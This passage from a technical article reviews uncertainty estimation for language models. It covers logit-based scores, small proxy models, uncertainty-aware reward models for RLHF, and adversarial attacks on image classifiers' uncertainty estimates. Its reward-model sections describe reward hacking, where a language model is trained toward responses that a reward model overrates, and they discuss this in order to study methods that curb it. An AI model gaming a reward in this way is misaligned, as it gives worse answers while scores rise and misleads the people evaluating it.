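LogTokU did best for every model, beating token entropy by 2 to 7 points, and it needs only one answer. In a second experiment, which used EU alone, the models labelled the emotions in tweets and gave a second label only when EU was low. They gained a point if the second label was right and lost one if it was wrong. EU beat entropy for all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. The size of the logits therefore seems to contain useful information.

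### A level that training does not set

It is less clear that this information is an amount of evidence. Ma and colleagues note that logits of 20 and 18 give the same softmax probabilities as 30 and 28, 88% and 12%. With K = 2, EU is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second, while AU is 0.68 for both. The second pair therefore counts as about 50% more reliable, even though the model makes the same prediction. The Dirichlet's mean also differs from that prediction. For the first pair, it is 20/38, or 53%, rather than 88%.

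Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which leaves the overall level of the logits free because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss. Ma and colleagues argue that training constrains the logits anyway, because cross-entropy can be rewritten as an evidential loss plus a remainder that limits their size. Rewriting the loss this way does not add a constraint, because the two parts still sum to cross-entropy. If adding a constant to every logit changes one part, it changes the other by the opposite amount.

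They also suggest that logits accumulate like a count, so that a question seen 3,000 times in training produces larger logits than one seen three times. But the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Once the predictions match how often each answer occurs, these gradients average to zero, and further repetitions do not push the logits up. Even in networks trained with a Dirichlet loss, the designer's settings fix the precision on familiar inputs, and here nobody has chosen a value for it.

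The results may be good because the top logits also reflect how far the leading candidates stand above the rest of the vocabulary, which cross-entropy does constrain. One could test this by subtracting the average logit at each position before computing the scores. If the AUROC stayed the same, the absolute level would not matter. Until this is tested, the scores are best treated as a ranking within a single model.

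### A small model rereads the answer

Many commercial models do not reveal their logits, so Cui, Ma and colleagues use a small open model as a proxy in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026). They fine-tune the proxy to imitate the large model, using about 1,000 of the large model's answers to 100 prompts. They also train a second network to distinguish the two models' answers, and train the proxy to produce answers that this network misclassifies. To assess a new answer from the large model, they run it through the proxy token by token and use the proxy's logits in the formulas above.

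With a 3-billion-parameter proxy, this method had an AUROC of 80.8% on GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, compared with 66.1% for the best method that samples several answers. For LLaMA2-70B, the proxy reached 80.2%, while the large model's own logits gave 72.2%.

However, the same proxy without any fine-tuning already scored 77.8% on GPT-4's answers and 78.0% on LLaMA2-70B's, so most of the performance doesn't come from learning to imitate the large model. The score may mainly reflect an answer's plausibility according to a small model, which is useful for flagging mistakes but doesn't measure GPT-4's knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the proxy scored 69.4% on answers from Qwen3-32B, while that model's own logits scored 75.2%.

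### Reward models with error bars

Reward models are the closest thing in current use to a model of human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. RLHF then trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

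Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the responses get worse. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, this can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average, because training concentrates on the responses whose scores are too high. The resulting answers are typically long, repetitive or exaggerated.

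If the reward model outputs a distribution, training can discount uncertain scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for this by imagining an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low rewards but pays for the size of the shift. The reward to use is then

−b ln(average of exp(−r/b))

where r is a draw from the reward distribution and b is the weight on the penalty for drifting. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2b). The same formula covers older rules for combining several reward models. With a very large b it gives their average, and as b approaches zero it gives the lowest score.

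Suppose response A has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has a mean of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. With b = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 1.96 for A and 1.5 for B, so A ranks higher. With b = 5, they are 2.0 and 2.4, so B ranks higher.

The scale of the uncertainties hardly matters for flagging doubtful cases, which depends mainly on their ranking, but it changes what the language model learns when they are used to adjust rewards. If the network made every standard deviation three times too large, the adjusted rewards with b = 5 would be 1.96 and 1.6, and A would score higher. Hahami and colleagues likewise warn that the correction helps only if σ follows the true epistemic uncertainty. The designer also has to choose whether to penalise uncertainty at all, since a Bayesian version of their derivation, without the adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2b),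 which favours uncertain responses.

### A later and higher peak

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a Gaussian reward model in training in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They subtracted a multiple of an uncertainty score from the mean reward. The score is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, rather than σ. A judge model compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's, and the table shows the highest win rate and the training step when it occurred.

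| Reward model | Highest win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five models, average score | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Gaussian with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalty delayed over-optimisation and raised peak performance, but performance still declined afterwards. With no penalty, the Gaussian model did about as well as an ordinary one, and with five times the chosen penalty weight, training was unstable. Penalising σ directly worked less well than penalising the overlap.

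However, the overlap score counts a response with an exceptionally high reward as certain, because it overlaps little with the others, even though over-optimisation produces such responses. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 if their means are equal and 0.04 if their means are 5 apart. Part of the benefit may therefore come from favouring responses that stand out from the average rather than from avoiding unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues did find higher scores on unfamiliar data, including legal questions and Japanese text, but they averaged the overlap within each dataset, so the scores would also rise if the model gave all the unfamiliar responses similar rewards.

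### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between responses may not determine the width of a reward distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response has a Gaussian reward with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer the first of two responses is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

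where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give 76%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten also gives 76%, so no amount of comparison data can choose between the two versions. Yet the second has a hundred times the variance, and the adjustment μ − σ²/(2b) would treat them very differently.

To solve this, Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels for individual responses, showing whether each one exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. They prove that two thresholds are always enough, and report better reward models and RLHF results on four datasets where annotators often disagree. The labels came from other reward models or from language models acting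 as judges, so the learned scale depends on those sources.

In this model, s represents disagreement between people, which is data uncertainty. A large s may mean that a response is controversial, not that it is unfamiliar. Subtracting s would discourage controversial responses, but it might not prevent over-optimisation.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use a beta distribution over the probability that one response is preferred to another. Their reward model also reads example comparisons that show what the user wants. Adding examples raised its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%.

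The loss is belief matching with two classes, and the weight on its KL term is λ/N. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a flat prior, the best precision is 2 + N/λ. With λ = 0.5, this is 4 for one example and 34 for sixteen. The best precision rises with the number of examples, by the same amount whether or not they are relevant to the comparison. Hong and colleagues present the finite optimum as protection against over-optimisation, because it keeps the preferred response's probability below 1. This limits confidence on training pairs but does not make the network uncertain about responses unlike those in training.

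Other designs get the uncertainty from the network's last layer or its features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) puts a distribution over the last layer's weights. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose features differ from those of the fine-tuning data, relative to how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, a shift of 1 counts ten times as much in the second. This penalty grows with distance in feature space by construction, which isn't guaranteed for the width of a distribution that a network learns to output.

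### Training on attacked images

RLHF in effect trains a language model to find responses that the reward model overrates. If the reward includes a penalty for uncertainty, this training also favours responses whose uncertainty is underestimated. It therefore matters whether second-order networks' uncertainty estimates stay accurate on inputs chosen to mislead them. The best evidence comes from adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which an image is changed slightly to cause a wrong prediction.

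In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales trained on adversarial images in place of an ordinary outlier set. The reverse KL loss let them set a target that favors the correct class with little evidence. For CIFAR-10, the target Dirichlet parameters are 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, compared with 101 and 1 for a normal image. The resulting distribution is spread widely but still favors one class, which would also suit the "B".

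The evaluation measured the joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it both changes the prediction and escapes detection. The detector's threshold is set so that this rate equals the share of normal images wrongly rejected. If every attack changes the prediction and the network is as certain about attacked images as about normal ones, the rate is 0.5, its maximum.

The attackers knew how the detector worked. After 1,000 search steps per attack, the joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5 against the others. These included an ordinary network, one with standard adversarial training, and dropout versions of both. Attacks prepared on a separate copy of the prior network failed completely. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

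A rate of 0.25 is still too high for most practical uses, because a quarter of attacks succeed and the detector rejects a quarter of normal images. Stronger attacks may also be possible. The attacks aimed to imitate normal class probabilities, while the detector used mutual information, which also depends on the Dirichlet's precision. Attacks that aimed to imitate the whole Dirichlet did worse, apparently because they were harder to optimise. Malinin and Gales did not test several other strong attacks, and they describe the gain as an increase in the computation an attacker needs.

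### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four Dirichlet networks without this special training. They attacked the networks by trying to change either the predicted class or the differential entropy. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent, for CIFAR-10 networks. The attacked images lie within a distance of 0.5 of the originals. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is an average change of less than 1% of the range.

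| Network | Finding correct predictions, normal | Attacked | Detecting house numbers, normal | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 98.7 | 7.8 | 81.8 | 23.3 |
| Prior network | 92.9 | 37.6 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 97.6 | 18.1 | 82.8 | 20.8 |
| Evidential network | 97.9 | 10.2 | 80.3 | 34.6 |

Part of the sharp drop in the first pair of columns is due to the metric used there. Unlike AUROC, that metric falls when there are fewer correct predictions to find, and the attacks greatly reduced accuracy.

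On house numbers, three of the four networks did worse than guessing, which would score about 28% given the sizes of the two test sets. With larger changes, the prior network and the distilled ensemble fell to 15.4%, about the lowest score possible. Both then rated nearly every attacked house number as more familiar than the real CIFAR-10 images.

Uncertainty did not reveal attacks on the predicted class either. With the largest changes to the images, all four networks scored between 31% and 43% at telling attacked images from normal ones, where guessing gives 50%. Estimated uncertainty tended to be lower for the attacked images than for the originals, although these attacks did not target it.

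Kopetzki and colleagues then trained the networks on attacked or noisy images and counted how many familiar and OOD images each one classified correctly with a guarantee that small changes to the image would not alter the result. Networks that improved on one group usually got worse on the other. In an extreme case, a prior network trained on attacks against its differential entropy correctly identified all of the house numbers and none of the CIFAR-10 images at one noise level, then all of the CIFAR-10 images and none of the house numbers at a higher one. Training with random noise gave more balanced results for the other three networks. At the lowest noise level, for instance, the distilled ensemble correctly identified 69% of familiar images and 86% of house numbers with a guarantee.
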